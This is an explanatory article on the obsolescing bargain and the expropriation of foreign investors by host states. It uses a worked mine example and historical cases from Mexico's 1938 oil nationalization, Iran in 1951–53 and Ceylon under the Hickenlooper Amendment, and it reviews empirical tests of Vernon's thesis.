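# The obsolescing bargain and the expropriation of foreign investors by host states

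## Why a promise to a foreign investor can lose its force

The obsolescing bargain is a pattern in which a government offers good terms to attract a foreign company's investment, and the terms erode once the company has spent its money. The American economist Raymond Vernon first set out the idea in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, by Eden, Lenway and Schuler, describes a first deal that favours the company, assets that then become hostages, and government demands that range from higher taxes to complete seizure.

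The host state is the country that receives the investment, and the home state is the country the investor comes from. Most states own the minerals under their soil. Larkin's *From Business Plans to International Rights* gives the example of Tanzania, where a private miner cannot simply buy land and dig. A company needs the state's permission, and for a large project it usually gets this through a concession, a long-term contract that lets it extract a resource or run a service in return for payments. The host state therefore both signs the contract and makes the law that governs it.

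### Money that cannot leave

An investment is sunk when the money has gone into assets that the owner cannot move or resell for anything near their cost. Boadway and Keen (2009), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design*, note that an oil company can tow an offshore platform to another field but cannot recover what it spent looking for the oil. Sunk investment can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, most of it spent before the first sale. According to Daniel and Sunley (2008), in *Contractual Assurances of Fiscal Stability*, a large oilfield may need perhaps ten years of exploration and development, followed by 20 to 25 years of production, which is far longer than most governments last.

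*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press to show what an investor puts at risk. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, a price at which the owner just breaks even. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The remaining $3,000 is what economists call a quasi-rent, meaning earnings the owner needs to recover the investment but does not need to keep the press where it is. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can push the price down almost to that level and gain nearly $2,000 a day. If there is no second publisher, the whole $3,000 is at risk.

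In a hold-up, one partner demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot recover. A foreign investor who has built a mine is exposed to this because only the host state can license the ore beneath it, so the investor cannot turn to another state.

### A mine in numbers

Suppose a company spends 1,000 to build a mine that it could then resell for 100. If the company runs the mine instead, it earns 200 a year, after running costs, for ten years. The ore is then exhausted and the mine is worthless. For simplicity, assume that money in year ten is worth as much as money in year one.

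The mine will bring in 2,000, and the company has to recover the 1,000 it invests. Before construction, the host state can therefore demand at most 1,000 in total, because the company will stay away if the state wants more. If the two sides agree on a tax of 80 a year, the state will collect 800 over ten years and the company will make a profit of 200.

Once the mine opens, the company has already spent the 1,000, so that cost no longer affects its decision. It can sell its assets for 100 or run the mine and earn 2,000 minus tax. The state can therefore take up to 1,900 in tax before selling becomes the better choice. That limit is 900 higher than before the company invested, because the company cannot recover 900 of the 1,000.

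| Tax per year | State's total | Company's final result | Would the company have built? | Does it keep the mine running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (as agreed) | 800 | profit of 200 | yes | yes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | indifferent | yes |
| 150 | 1,500 | loss of 500 | no | yes |
| 190 | 1,900 | loss of 900 | no | indifferent |

The company would never have invested if it had expected a tax between 100 and 190 a year, but it will stay if the tax rises to that level afterwards. It is exposed to this risk for a long time, because at the agreed rate it keeps 120 a year and needs more than eight of the ten years to recover its outlay. The Natural Resource Governance Institute suggests that this kind of worry may be one reason investors like tax terms that let them recover their costs early.

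The figure of 1,900 is a ceiling. A real government might get less, because the company can threaten to leave and take its engineers. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) models this as a bargain in which each side gets roughly what it would have without a deal plus half of what the deal adds. Before construction, neither side has anything to lose, so they split the gains evenly. Afterwards, if talks break down, the company loses its investment and the host state keeps it. Suppose the state could seize the mine and, with less experienced managers, still earn 1,200 from it. Leaving the company in charge would add 800. The company gets half of that, 400, after investing 1,000, and the state gets 1,600 without seizing anything. The better the state could run the mine alone, the less the company gets.

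### Why the promise alone is weak

The state promised to take only 80 a year, but Boadway and Keen stress that a government can break such a promise without any duplicity. An efficient tax is light on activities that would move to avoid it and heavy on those that can't. Investors can still take a planned mine elsewhere but can't move a finished one, so the efficient tax is low before construction and high after. Even a government that cared only about its citizens would see that the extra 1,100 could pay for schools, at the expense of shareholders abroad. Economists call it time inconsistency when the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out.

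A promise can also lose its force when the government changes. A minister may make it sincerely and then lose the next election to someone who won't keep it. Daniel and Sunley consider attempts to declare a tax regime unchangeable by law usually insufficient, because "what parliaments enact parliaments may undo." The company wants a credible commitment, a promise it can believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the state worse off.

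The host state can break its word in several ways, and the law treats them differently even where the company loses the same sum. A tax rise leaves the company with its mine and, unless the state promised otherwise, is an ordinary use of state power. In a forced renegotiation, the state threatens something worse, such as cancelling the concession, until the company signs new terms, so on paper the company has consented. In an expropriation, the state takes the property itself, with or without compensation. This is called nationalization when it transfers a company or a whole industry to state ownership. UNCTAD's *Expropriation*, a guide from the United Nations' trade and development body, also covers indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the title but loses most of the property's value or control over it. If the state does this through a series of smaller steps, lawyers call it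 creeping expropriation.

International law allows a state to expropriate foreign property if it does so for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process of law and with compensation. A tax can also amount to expropriation. UNCTAD cites a case between the oil company Occidental and Ecuador in which the tribunal accepted this principle but found that no expropriation had occurred. The usual threshold is a total or near-total loss. A tax of 110 a year on the mine would turn the whole venture into a loss for the company, but a claim of expropriation would probably fail because the mine would still be a working business with an income of 90 a year. Much of what an investor fears would therefore not qualify as expropriation before a tribunal.

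### How both sides lose

A company that foresees all this does not build the mine, so it forgoes a profit of 200 and the host state forgoes 800 in tax.

Companies are seldom certain that a state will cheat them, but the risk alone can keep them out. If the company thinks the state might take the full 1,900 as soon as the mine is finished, it weighs a profit of 200 against a loss of 900. If it cares only about the average outcome, it loses interest once the risk passes about 18 percent. The state can compensate by offering a lower tax. At a risk of 25 percent, the tax has to fall from 80 to 70 a year, which costs the treasury 100 over the life of the mine even if the state intends to keep its word. Above about 53 percent, even a promise of no tax would not bring the company in. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, likewise says in its guiding principles on contracts for mines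 and oilfields that perceived risk either raises the return investors require or keeps them out.

Klein and colleagues thought the relevance of hold-up to investment in politically unstable countries was "painfully obvious" and mentioned it only in a footnote. Evidence on the size of the effect came much later. In *Institutions and the Location of Oil Exploration*, Cust and Harding (2020) compared oil and gas drilling on either side of national borders in 88 countries between 1966 and 2010. They assumed that the people who drew the borders did not know where the oil was, so the geology should be similar on both sides while the governments differ. They estimate that more than twice as much drilling took place on the side with better institutions. In developing countries, the largest international oil companies were especially sensitive to institutional quality.

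This fits the hold-up explanation but doesn't separate it from others. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Cust and Harding (2017) ranked countries by broad measures such as political rights and constraints on the executive, which affect much more than the safety of contracts. They also caution that host states decide how much drilling to allow. Mexico banned foreign companies from drilling for oil from 1938 to 2013, so an undrilled stretch of seabed on its side of the Gulf may be due more to that ban than to investors' fears.

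### When the host state has a case

Some contracts deserve to be reopened, and some bind a host state that never agreed to them, so temptation is not the only reason a state might break its word.

Northern Rhodesia is an example of the latter. As it prepared for independence as Zambia in 1964, the British South Africa Company still held the territory's mineral rights. Time's *Relic of Empire* traced them to a deal with King Lewanika in the days of Cecil Rhodes, who founded the company under a charter from Queen Victoria. Arthur Wina, the finance minister, told Reuter that the people of Zambia would not pay for resources which "really belong to them" (*Talks Break Down*, in the newspaper archive Papers Past). The company gave way hours before independence. According to Hansard (1964), the record of the British Parliament, it received £2 million each from Britain and Zambia, paid *ex gratia*,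 meaning without any admission that the money was owed. Ngoma (2026), in *Black power vs. white capital*, notes that this was a fraction of the value the company had earlier put on the rights, and argues that the dispute was over the legitimacy of the rights as well as their price. The new Zambian state had made no promise to the company, so the arithmetic of the mine, which starts from a promise by the host state, does not cover this dispute.

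Other governments sign freely and later regret it. Mongolia passed a minerals law in 1997 that the United States Geological Survey described as the most liberal in the world, and its agreement with the mining company Centerra Gold provided for no income tax for ten years. A government new to the industry may know far less than the company about the deposit. But Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal show that even a well-informed government can come to regret its agreement. A poor country with bad roads and few engineers has to leave the company a large share of the proceeds to attract any investment. As the country develops, it needs the company less, and a share that may have been right at the time looks too generous.

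High prices give the state a stronger reason to break its promise. If a higher ore price raises the mine's earnings from 200 to 400 a year, a fixed annual tax of 80 still yields the state 800 over ten years, while the company's profit over the same period rises from 200 to 2,200. The state's share of the surplus falls from 80 percent to 27 percent. Mongolia introduced a windfall profits tax in 2006 and Zambia did so in 2008, both during a commodity price boom.

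Companies reply, fairly up to a point, that some of what looks like a windfall covers the cost of failed searches. Boadway and Keen imagine a search that costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a deposit worth $160 million. After a success, a tax of $150 million seems to let the finder break even. But any tax above $60 million makes searching unprofitable on average, because each find also has to cover the cost of about nine failures, which the public never sees.

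Bad drafting causes part of the conflict. A tax that rises with profits gives the state a share of a boom without a broken promise, and Daniel and Sunley expect such a regime to hold up better than a rigid one. The OECD principles likewise favour contracts that adjust predictably to changed circumstances, and they recognize that companies as well as governments ask for new terms. Support has also weakened for the stabilization clause, in which the state promises not to apply later changes in law to the investor. IGF's *Evolving Standards on Stabilization* (2025), from an intergovernmental forum on mining, reports that the latest principles call for more limited use of the clause. These changes don't remove the investor's difficulty, however. The case for new terms is strongest during a price boom, but so is the state's temptation to grab, and a company deciding whether to build can't know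 whether it will later face a fair request or a grab.

### What could make the promise hold

In the example, the host state gains 1,100 by breaking its promise, because it can take 1,900 instead of the 800 it would have had anyway. A remedy has to make the breach cost the state more than that gain. Private firms usually respond to this problem by merging, and Klein and colleagues expected common ownership wherever the threat of hold-up was serious enough. Because a company cannot merge with a state, Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal examine a jointly owned mining company as the nearest substitute. They conclude that it would change little, since the state could still threaten to take away its partner's right to operate.

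An outside court or tribunal can order the host state to pay for the breach, but the order helps only if someone can make a sovereign state obey it. The prospect of future investment can also give a government a reason to keep its promise. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) describes how delaying investment, production and tax payments can produce a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps because the agreement's future value exceeds the gain from breaking it. The investor's home state can also threaten force, so that the host state has to weigh the 1,100 against a blockade.

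## Protection by force and diplomacy, to the late 1960s

Before there were investment treaties, an investor who had lost property abroad and got nothing from the local courts would ask the home state to take up the claim, a practice called diplomatic protection. The home state might send a note, propose a joint claims commission, withhold loans or send ships. It might also do nothing, because it had other interests to weigh. Most disputes did not lead to a blockade, but in the winter of 1902–03 British, German and Italian warships closed Venezuela's ports until its government pledged part of its customs revenue to foreign claimants.

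### The Calvo doctrine and the Hull formula

Latin American governments faced many such claims and wanted a rule against them. The Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo proposed one in 1868. Under the Calvo doctrine, foreigners have a right only to the same treatment and the same courts as citizens, so their home states have no grounds to intervene. Some governments also put a Calvo clause into their contracts, by which a foreign company gave up diplomatic protection. The U.S. State Department refused to recognize these waivers because it regarded protection as the government's right, which a citizen could not sign away. At a 1930 conference in The Hague, 17 countries supported equal treatment as the most a foreigner could claim, while 21 opposed it, including every great power present.

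The opposing rule got its best-known wording in a dispute over Mexican farmland. Mexico had been expropriating land since 1915, and American owners put their losses since 1927 at about $10 million. On 21 July 1938 the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, sent a note that the State Department later published as *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)* (1938). Hull accepted that Mexico could take land for public purposes, but only if it paid. He wrote that taking land now and intending to pay some day was confiscation. His demand became the Hull formula, which requires compensation to be prompt, adequate (the full value) and effective (in money the owner can use).

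Hull conceded that a government could treat its own citizens as it liked, but argued that international law protected Americans whatever Mexican law provided. Mexico's foreign minister, Eduardo Hay, replied that no international law required payment, immediate or deferred, for expropriations "of a general and impersonal character", Time reported. Hay added that a foreigner who comes in search of gain accepts the risks along with the benefits.

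Both rules were open to abuse. Calvo's rule allowed a government that robbed its own citizens to rob foreigners too. Hull's rule barred a poor country from carrying out a land reform that touched foreigners unless it had the cash ready, and the claimant's own government often judged whether the payment was enough. In practice, Washington settled for less than Hull's rule required. In November 1938 it agreed that a commission would value the farms before Mexico paid for them. The *Memorandum by Mr. Joseph B. Baker*, by a State Department legal aide, conceded that Mexico's president had "some basis" for saying that the United States had accepted later payment.

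### Mexico, 1938

The dispute over oil involved much more money. Mexico's constitution of 1917 claimed everything under the soil for the nation, but in 1928 the government reaffirmed the companies' rights in fields they had worked before 1917, a promise that lasted until 1938. According to the U.S. State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*, Mexican Eagle, a subsidiary of Royal Dutch/Shell, produced over 60 percent of the country's oil and American firms about 30 percent.

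The American firms had little left to lose. Maurer (2011) shows in *The Empire Struck Back* that output had fallen every year from 1921 to 1933 as salt water flooded the wells. The one promising new field, Poza Rica, belonged to Mexican Eagle.

In November 1936 Mexico's oil workers' union demanded a large rise in pay and control over nearly all hiring. A government commission found that the companies could afford $7.3 million a year, about twice the $3.7 million they reported as profit for 1936. The government suspected them of hiding profits and put their true profit at $15.4 million. The companies offered $6.5 million if they could keep control of staffing. In March 1938 the Supreme Court upheld an award of the full $7.3 million, the companies refused to comply, and workers began seizing loading terminals. On 18 March President Lázaro Cárdenas nationalized the industry. Maurer thinks the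 American companies chose this fight to warn unions and governments elsewhere, especially in Venezuela, and expected Washington to protect them.

The oil companies began with a boycott of their own, but judges in the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands refused to treat the oil as stolen goods, and a French appeal court made Mexican Eagle pay damages to distributors whose cargoes it had held up. Britain also boycotted Mexican oil, though it had bought little of it, and demanded the return of Mexican Eagle's property in a note recorded in Hansard (1938). Mexico broke off relations. According to the State Department's history, Mexican oil exports fell by half. Time's *Mexico* (1940) reported a smaller drop, from 60,000 barrels a day to about 45,000, and the dismissal of one oil worker in six. Nazi Germany became the main customer, and a growing home market absorbed much of the rest.

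President Franklin Roosevelt had promised Latin America a "good neighbor" policy without intervention, and he did not want to push Mexico towards Germany. Secretary of State Cordell Hull instead used silver to put pressure on Mexico. Silver had provided 24 percent of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936, twice as much as oil taxes. In Maurer's account, Hull persuaded the US Treasury to suspend its purchases of Mexican silver and lower its support price from 45 to 43 cents an ounce. In the State Department's version, the Treasury's opposition forced Hull to back down. These accounts conflict, so it is uncertain how much the pressure cost Mexico.

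Two years after the seizure, Mexico had paid nothing. In a 1940 note to the Mexican ambassador, Hull proposed arbitration, but Mexico wanted its own courts to set the sum, as the Calvo doctrine required. Sinclair, one of the American companies, then made a separate deal for $8 million and 20 million barrels of oil at 25 cents below the market price, a discount worth another $5 million. With war under way, Washington pressed the other companies to settle. In 1942 two engineers, one for each government, valued the remaining American claims at about $24 million, and Mexico eventually paid about $30 million.

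Mexico wanted up to $150 million in new US loans, and the US government withheld them at Britain's request until Mexico settled with the British. Mexico agreed to pay $81.5 million, and the total came to $132.8 million by the last instalment in 1962.

Maurer concludes that Mexico more than fully compensated the companies. In 1938 dollars, he values the payments to Jersey Standard (now ExxonMobil) at $19.4 million, against the $19.2 million it had paid for its Mexican business. He values the payments to Mexican Eagle at $43.6 million, against its stock-market value of $12.2 million in 1936. For these figures he uses an interest rate of 3.2 percent, the rate at which the US government lent to Mexico. A private lender would have charged more to a country in default on its foreign debt. At 8 percent, Jersey Standard's payments were worth about $15 million, so it lost money, while Mexican Eagle's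 were worth roughly $21 million, still well above its 1936 value. Share prices may also have been low because investors already feared a seizure. Maurer doubts this because the companies kept exploring and invested where they found oil.

The nationalization brought Mexico little income at first. Excluding excise taxes, mainly on petrol, the government's real oil revenue exceeded its earlier level in only one of the next eight years. Real pay in the industry was about the same in 1944 as in 1937. But Mexico kept the oil, and the US government, which had tried to use loans to get foreign companies readmitted, gave up in 1950.

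### Iran, 1951–53

Iran's parliament voted in March 1951 to nationalize the oil industry, which the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (now BP) had built and still ran. Mohammad Mossadegh, who led the campaign and soon became prime minister, had tried without success to get better terms. The British government was the company's largest shareholder, so the home state was defending its own investment.

Officials in Britain's Ministry of Fuel and Power feared that a settlement on Mossadegh's terms would endanger foreign investments elsewhere. "We have a duty to stay and use force to protect our interest," they wrote, as quoted in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026). Britain did not invade, but it withdrew the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's staff, threatened buyers of Iranian oil with lawsuits and took Iran to the International Court of Justice, which ruled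 in 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. According to the same paper, Britain and the United States both used political influence and naval deployments to keep Iranian oil off the market.

The boycott did far more damage than the one against Mexico. Iran had a small home market, and the big companies could replace its oil by pumping more in neighbouring countries. Output fell by more than 90 percent between 1950 and 1952, and the government lost the revenue from it. In August 1953 the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, organized a coup that removed Mossadegh.

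Even then Anglo-Iranian did not recover what it had lost. Under a 1954 settlement, Iran kept formal ownership of its oil and received half the profits, while a consortium of foreign companies ran the industry. Anglo-Iranian held 40 percent of the consortium, and American companies, which had owned nothing in Iran's oilfields before the dispute, held another 40 percent.

### Aid as a weapon: the Hickenlooper Amendment

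The United States could also withdraw foreign aid, which did not require sending anyone abroad. In 1962 Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment over President Kennedy's strong objections (McInnis, *The American Congress and Foreign Policy Making*). It required the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and did not, within six months, take appropriate steps towards speedy compensation at full value. *Requiem for Hickenlooper* (Lillich, 1975) traces the law to Congress's frustration after Cuba's nationalizations. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) connects it to Brazil's seizure of a telephone company in 1962.

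The law required the president to cut off aid, and Senator Hickenlooper argued that only a mandatory cut would deter expropriation. He had a point, because a home state's threat, like a host state's promise, can be hard to believe. Once the property has been taken, cutting off aid damages relations and may not recover anything, so a president who is free to let the matter drop often will.

Washington applied the amendment once, against Ceylon (now Sri Lanka). Ceylon had taken over installations belonging to the American companies Esso and Caltex in 1962 and had also taken property from Shell. On 8 February 1963 the United States announced that it was suspending aid. *Ceylon And U.S. Aid* (1963), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, put the cut at over a million dollars and noted that food for schools and mothers would continue.

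Within days, observers in the capital expected the suspension to lead the government to revive a plan to take over the whole oil trade, according to a Reuter report in The Press, *Ceylon Oil* (1963). The government introduced the necessary bill in July, and Hansard (1963) records Britain protesting in Hull's words. That month a White House adviser told Kennedy that relations had gone "from bad to worse", as Lanka Reporter's *Secret White House Memo* recounts. A threat to cut off aid stops restraining a government once it is carried out, and Thomas and Worrall's explanation is that Ceylon had already lost its aid and so had nothing further to lose.

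Ceylon eventually paid. In 1965, after an election brought in a new government, it signed compensation agreements with Caltex, Esso and Shell. The Shell agreement based compensation on fair market value, according to Hansard (1966). The aid cut may have helped, but the change of government is the simpler explanation.

In a similar dispute with Peru in 1969, President Nixon avoided applying the law a second time by treating continuing talks as "appropriate steps". One commentator, Eder, blamed this leniency for later seizures in Chile, though he admitted he could not prove it. Most of the companies concerned had by then turned against the amendment. The Council of the Americas, whose members held 90 percent of US direct investment in Latin America, asked Congress to repeal it. Congress instead allowed the president to waive it from 1973, which removed the feature Hickenlooper had thought essential.

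### What force secured, and at whose expense

It is hard to measure how well force protected investors, because when a threat works, there is no seizure to record. Paltseva and colleagues believe that the treatment of Iran frightened other governments, and that over the following decade very few developing countries dared to reopen deals with multinational companies. Egypt and Cuba were large exceptions. Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company in 1956, and when Britain and France invaded alongside Israel, American pressure made them withdraw. Cuba seized American property on a huge scale in 1959–60 and kept it, even after the United States backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961.

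Protection was also unreliable for the investor, since it depended on what else the home state wanted. Harold Ickes, Roosevelt's interior secretary, thought that bad feeling in Latin America could do the United States more harm than all the oil in Mexico was worth. The oil companies in Mexico were paid but did not get their fields back. Anglo-Iranian had far stronger backing and still lost most of its position in Iran, partly to companies from the United States, which had helped it.

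Host states lost the most from this protection. Iran lost more than two years of oil income, and then its government was overthrown. The threat of force also affected countries that never seized anything. In the example of the mine, a company backed by a navy can hold the state to a tax of 80 a year even if the ore price doubles or the original contract was unfair. In their oilfield study, Paltseva and colleagues found that host states' share of oil profits rose after the threat receded, even under contracts that dated from before 1967, which suggests that the threat had been holding the share down. Taxpayers in the home states also lost, since they paid for the ships and the aid while shareholders kept the returns.

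### The retreat after 1967

By the late 1960s the main home states were less willing to intervene. Britain announced in 1967 that it would withdraw its forces from "east of Suez", and left the Persian Gulf in 1971. The United States had more than 20,000 soldiers in Vietnam by 1964, and the war turned much of the American public against fighting abroad. Decolonization had also created many new states that insisted on controlling their own resources, which made intervention harder to justify.

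Paltseva and colleagues statistically tested a count of American, British and French military interventions between 1945 and 2000 for lasting shifts in the average, without choosing a year in advance. They found a single break, in 1967, when the average fell from about 2.4 interventions a year to about 1.

Not all of that decline concerned investors. Military interventions have many purposes, and part of the decline probably reflects the end of colonial wars. The count may also miss covert operations such as the coup in Iran, and with interventions still averaging one a year, host states had reason to fear them. But the change was large enough for governments to notice, and seizures of foreign companies rose sharply in the following years.

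## Vernon's thesis and the disputes over it

In April 1967, Raymond Vernon spoke to a meeting of international lawyers about long-run trends in concession contracts. He developed the subject in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and returned to it in *Storm over the Multinationals* (1977). Western military interventions began to decline in 1967, but Vernon's explanation does not depend on a retreat by the home states. He found the cause in the project itself, whose success weakens the company's position even if nothing has changed abroad.

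Vernon ran a research project at Harvard that studied 187 of the largest American multinationals and later added European and Japanese ones. Eden recounts in *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000) that Vernon thought some conflict was inevitable, because a company answers to its shareholders and works across borders, while a government answers to its citizens and has authority only at home. The obsolescing bargain was one of several topics in the 1971 book, and Vernon applied it to natural resources. The book's title misled people because it suggests that companies were overpowering governments, whereas the obsolescing bargain describes the reverse. Vernon (1981), in *Sovereignty at Bay ten years after*, complained that some writers had credited him with a model he did not hold. In another retrospective, Vernon (1993) advised young authors to resist a title that "carries only half the message".

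Other economists had already treated these deals as bargains. Edith Penrose examined in 1959 how Middle Eastern governments and oil companies divided their profits, and Charles Kindleberger published a book of lectures on direct investment in 1969. Bennett and Sharpe (1979), in *Agenda Setting and Bargaining Power*, credit Kindleberger with the classic description of foreign investment as a bilateral monopoly, in which one seller faces one buyer. Each side would usually settle for much less than it gets. In the example of the mine, any total tax between zero and 1,000 leaves both sides better off than no mine, and economists cannot predict from theory alone which figure they will agree on. That depends on bargaining power, and Vernon's thesis is about how that power shifts over the life of a project.

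### Why the terms should change

Vernon's thesis combines four mechanisms, and they imply different dates for the change.

If sunk capital is what matters, the host state should act early. Its position improves as the company spends and is strongest when construction ends. Each year it then waits at the agreed tax lets the company take out another 120. The mine's success makes little difference, since even a disappointing mine is worth running once it has been built. The 1938 seizure of Mexico's oil does not fit this timing. Output had begun to fall in 1921, so the companies had probably sunk most of their money long before the seizure.

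Resolving uncertainty can strengthen the state's bargaining position before anyone has built anything. In Boadway and Keen's example, in which searches can fail, companies stop looking if the state wants more than $60 million of a find worth $160 million. But once one company has found the deposit, another could take it over without searching and would accept a tax of up to $160 million. On this reasoning, the state should ask for new terms soon after a discovery or the first profitable production, and only where the search succeeded. Companies that arrive later, when everyone knows the geology, should get harsher terms from the start, even though they have no sunk investment.

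A host state also learns the business, which takes longer. In Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal's bargain, the company got 400 from the mine because the state could earn only 1,200 alone. If local engineers learn enough for the state to earn 1,600 alone, the company's share falls to 200. The company's terms should therefore worsen gradually as local people take over the technical jobs. Once the state has learned enough, it is likely to press every company in the industry for better terms at about the same time, however old each mine is.

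A project's success can also make its original terms look unfair in the host country. Eden and colleagues describe how a government's opinion of a deal worsens over time, especially if the project earns more than either side expected and the company sends the profits abroad. On this account, the timing of demands for new terms depends on politics. They should come during a price boom, when the profits are easy to see, or around an election, and even a government that could not run the mine itself may make them.

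In an old and profitable mine, the capital is sunk, the ore is proven, the staff are trained and the public has noticed the profits, all at once. A single case such as Chilean copper can therefore hardly show which mechanism weakened the investor's bargaining position. Manufacturing is more informative because some of these conditions are often missing.

### When the bargain should hold

Vernon thought that companies regained their original advantage when their industry's technology became more demanding or its most efficient scale grew. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, points out that this important qualification to Vernon's thesis was already in *Sovereignty at Bay*. Suppose a new technique raises what the company can earn from the mine from 2,000 to 2,400, while the state alone could still earn only 1,200. The company's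 share then rises from 400 to 600. Kobrin thought something like this had happened in oil, where deep offshore fields and the recovery of hard-to-reach oil had given the companies back at least some of their power.

A company is also safer if it exports through its own network. A factory that makes gearboxes for one company's cars is worth little to a state that seizes it, because the only likely buyer of the gearboxes is the company that lost the factory. The network also limits what a state can gain from milder demands. Bennett and Sharpe (1979), in *Transnational corporations and the political economy of export promotion*, found that rigid demand within the companies and dependence on decisions made elsewhere hindered Mexico's efforts to increase car exports. Making a part more cheaply in Mexico does not ensure that the parent company will order more of it.

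Finally, the host state may need more capital. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program, foreign oil companies moved drilling rigs out of the country and cancelled new investments. They also enlisted the US government and, according to Eden and colleagues, defeated the program. The companies could not move their existing wells, but Canada wanted new ones. Thomas and Worrall later formally modeled this dependence on future investment.

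### Mexican cars, 1960–64

Bennett and Sharpe interviewed car executives and government officials to reconstruct how Mexico acquired a car industry. In 1958 eleven firms ran assembly plants there, and buyers could choose from 117 models. The government wanted firms to manufacture cars in Mexico instead of assembling them from imported kits. Because the market was only 65,000 cars and trucks in 1962, the government also wanted very few firms, each large enough to be efficient. A committee led by the state development bank drew up proposals, and the government issued a decree in August 1962 after long talks with the companies.

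| Issue | Committee's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican content | at least 60 percent of each vehicle's direct cost | adopted |
| Number of car makers | three to five | no limit; ten of 18 applicants approved, one of them late |
| Ownership of car makers | Mexican majority | dropped |
| Models and parts | fewer models, rarer changes, some standard parts | dropped |
| Car makers' own production | engine machining and final assembly only | largely adopted |

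The government's main bargaining strength was its control of access to the market. No large car company wanted to leave a country to its rivals, so once Ford showed it was willing to manufacture in Mexico, the others followed, and the content rule met little resistance. A limit on the number of firms met more resistance, because each company feared being left out. The US ambassador told the responsible minister that Washington would look unfavourably on the exclusion of American firms. Japan, which bought about 70 percent of Mexico's cotton exports, threatened to buy less unless Mexico admitted Nissan. Mexico admitted the company two years after the deadline.

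Some Mexican officials thought Japan was bluffing, since its textile mills could not easily replace Mexico's long-fibred cotton. But the finance ministry and the ministry of industry and commerce disagreed, and a minister who hoped to become president had little reason to confront Ford or Japan. The government therefore never used the bargaining power it had. This matters for Vernon's thesis because a host state that gains power does not get new terms until somebody in its government is able and willing to demand them.

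Bennett and Sharpe concluded that in an industry like Mexico's car industry, bargaining power may shift towards the company after it invests. The state can use access to its market most effectively when the company is seeking to enter. Later, suppliers, dealers, workers and customers come to depend on the company, and a state that needs foreign technology cannot credibly threaten to nationalize. Some foreign owners did increase their control. Volkswagen bought the Mexican firm that held its licence in 1963, and Chrysler raised its stake in its Mexican partner from 33 to 99 percent by 1971.

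The case is weaker evidence for a reversal than it first appears. Ford had been assembling cars in Mexico since 1926 and General Motors since 1937, so they already had dealers and suppliers there in 1962. Yet Bennett and Sharpe found that these local allies were weak and disorganized, and that support from the US government helped the companies far more. Mexico also kept making demands. *Transnational corporations export promotion policies and US Mexican automotive trade* describes a 1969 policy that required car makers to offset their component imports with exports, and a June 1977 decree that significantly raised the required exports. The terms thus became stricter after the companies had built their factories, though the state never regained the power to reorganize the industry.

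### American factories in 49 countries

Kobrin tested the thesis on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He measured the result of the bargaining by the American parent's share of each subsidiary. Host states often wanted a local partner, and in a survey he cites, 57 percent of respondents gave government pressure as a motive for joint ventures in developing countries. Kobrin then used a Tobit regression, which accounts for the 100 percent limit on ownership, to estimate how ownership varied with features of the industry and the host country, such as research spending, trade within the company and the size of the economy.

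Kobrin found that ownership followed relative bargaining power, but he found no built-in tendency for bargains in manufacturing to obsolesce. Power could pass to the host state where the technology was mature and the company's operations were not closely integrated across borders. Where technology kept changing and integration was spreading, the bargain eroded very slowly, and the company's position could even improve. Host states found it hard to catch up, perhaps because companies did most of their research at home, so local engineers could learn to run a factory without learning how to design its next product. Kobrin reports in his notes that in 1982 American companies spent $260 million on research by or for their subsidiaries in developing countries, against $37.6 billion by and for the parent companies at home.

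*Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, by Fagre and Wells (1982), had suggested the same. Foreign ownership appeared to depend on the company's level of technology, how far it differentiated its products from its rivals', and how much of the subsidiary's output went to other parts of the company.

Ownership is an imperfect measure of the obsolescing bargain Vernon described, because a tax rise can wipe out a company's profit without reducing its share of the business. A high foreign share may also reflect that companies arrived before the host state restricted ownership. Kobrin notes that most of the foreign food companies were already in Mexico when it limited most foreign ownership to 49 percent in 1973. Research-intensive industries also tend to be the most integrated across borders, so it is hard to tell whether research intensity or integration protects a company.

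Kobrin compared different subsidiaries, while the thesis is about what happens to one bargain as it ages. Vachani came closer to testing that in 1995 by following firms over time. Eden and colleagues report that he studied American, British and European subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985, and found that those with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at keeping their terms. The technology result supports Kobrin. The size result is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the hold-up argument, in which a larger investment gives the state more to take, though a large investor may also be harder to replace.

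None of these statistics measures public resentment. The review essay *Political economy of foreign direct investment in Latin America* makes the broader criticism that newer research on the subject concentrated on external constraints and had no coherent account of how domestic politics shapes policy towards foreign firms.

### The political bargaining model

By the early 2000s, many business scholars thought the obsolescing bargain was no longer a useful model. Few governments still screened foreign companies at entry, and many competed to attract them. Eden and colleagues wanted to keep studying bargaining but drop the assumptions that it centres on entry and that the first deal must erode. In their political bargaining model, companies and governments negotiate repeatedly over many policies that affect an industry, and lobbying counts as negotiation.

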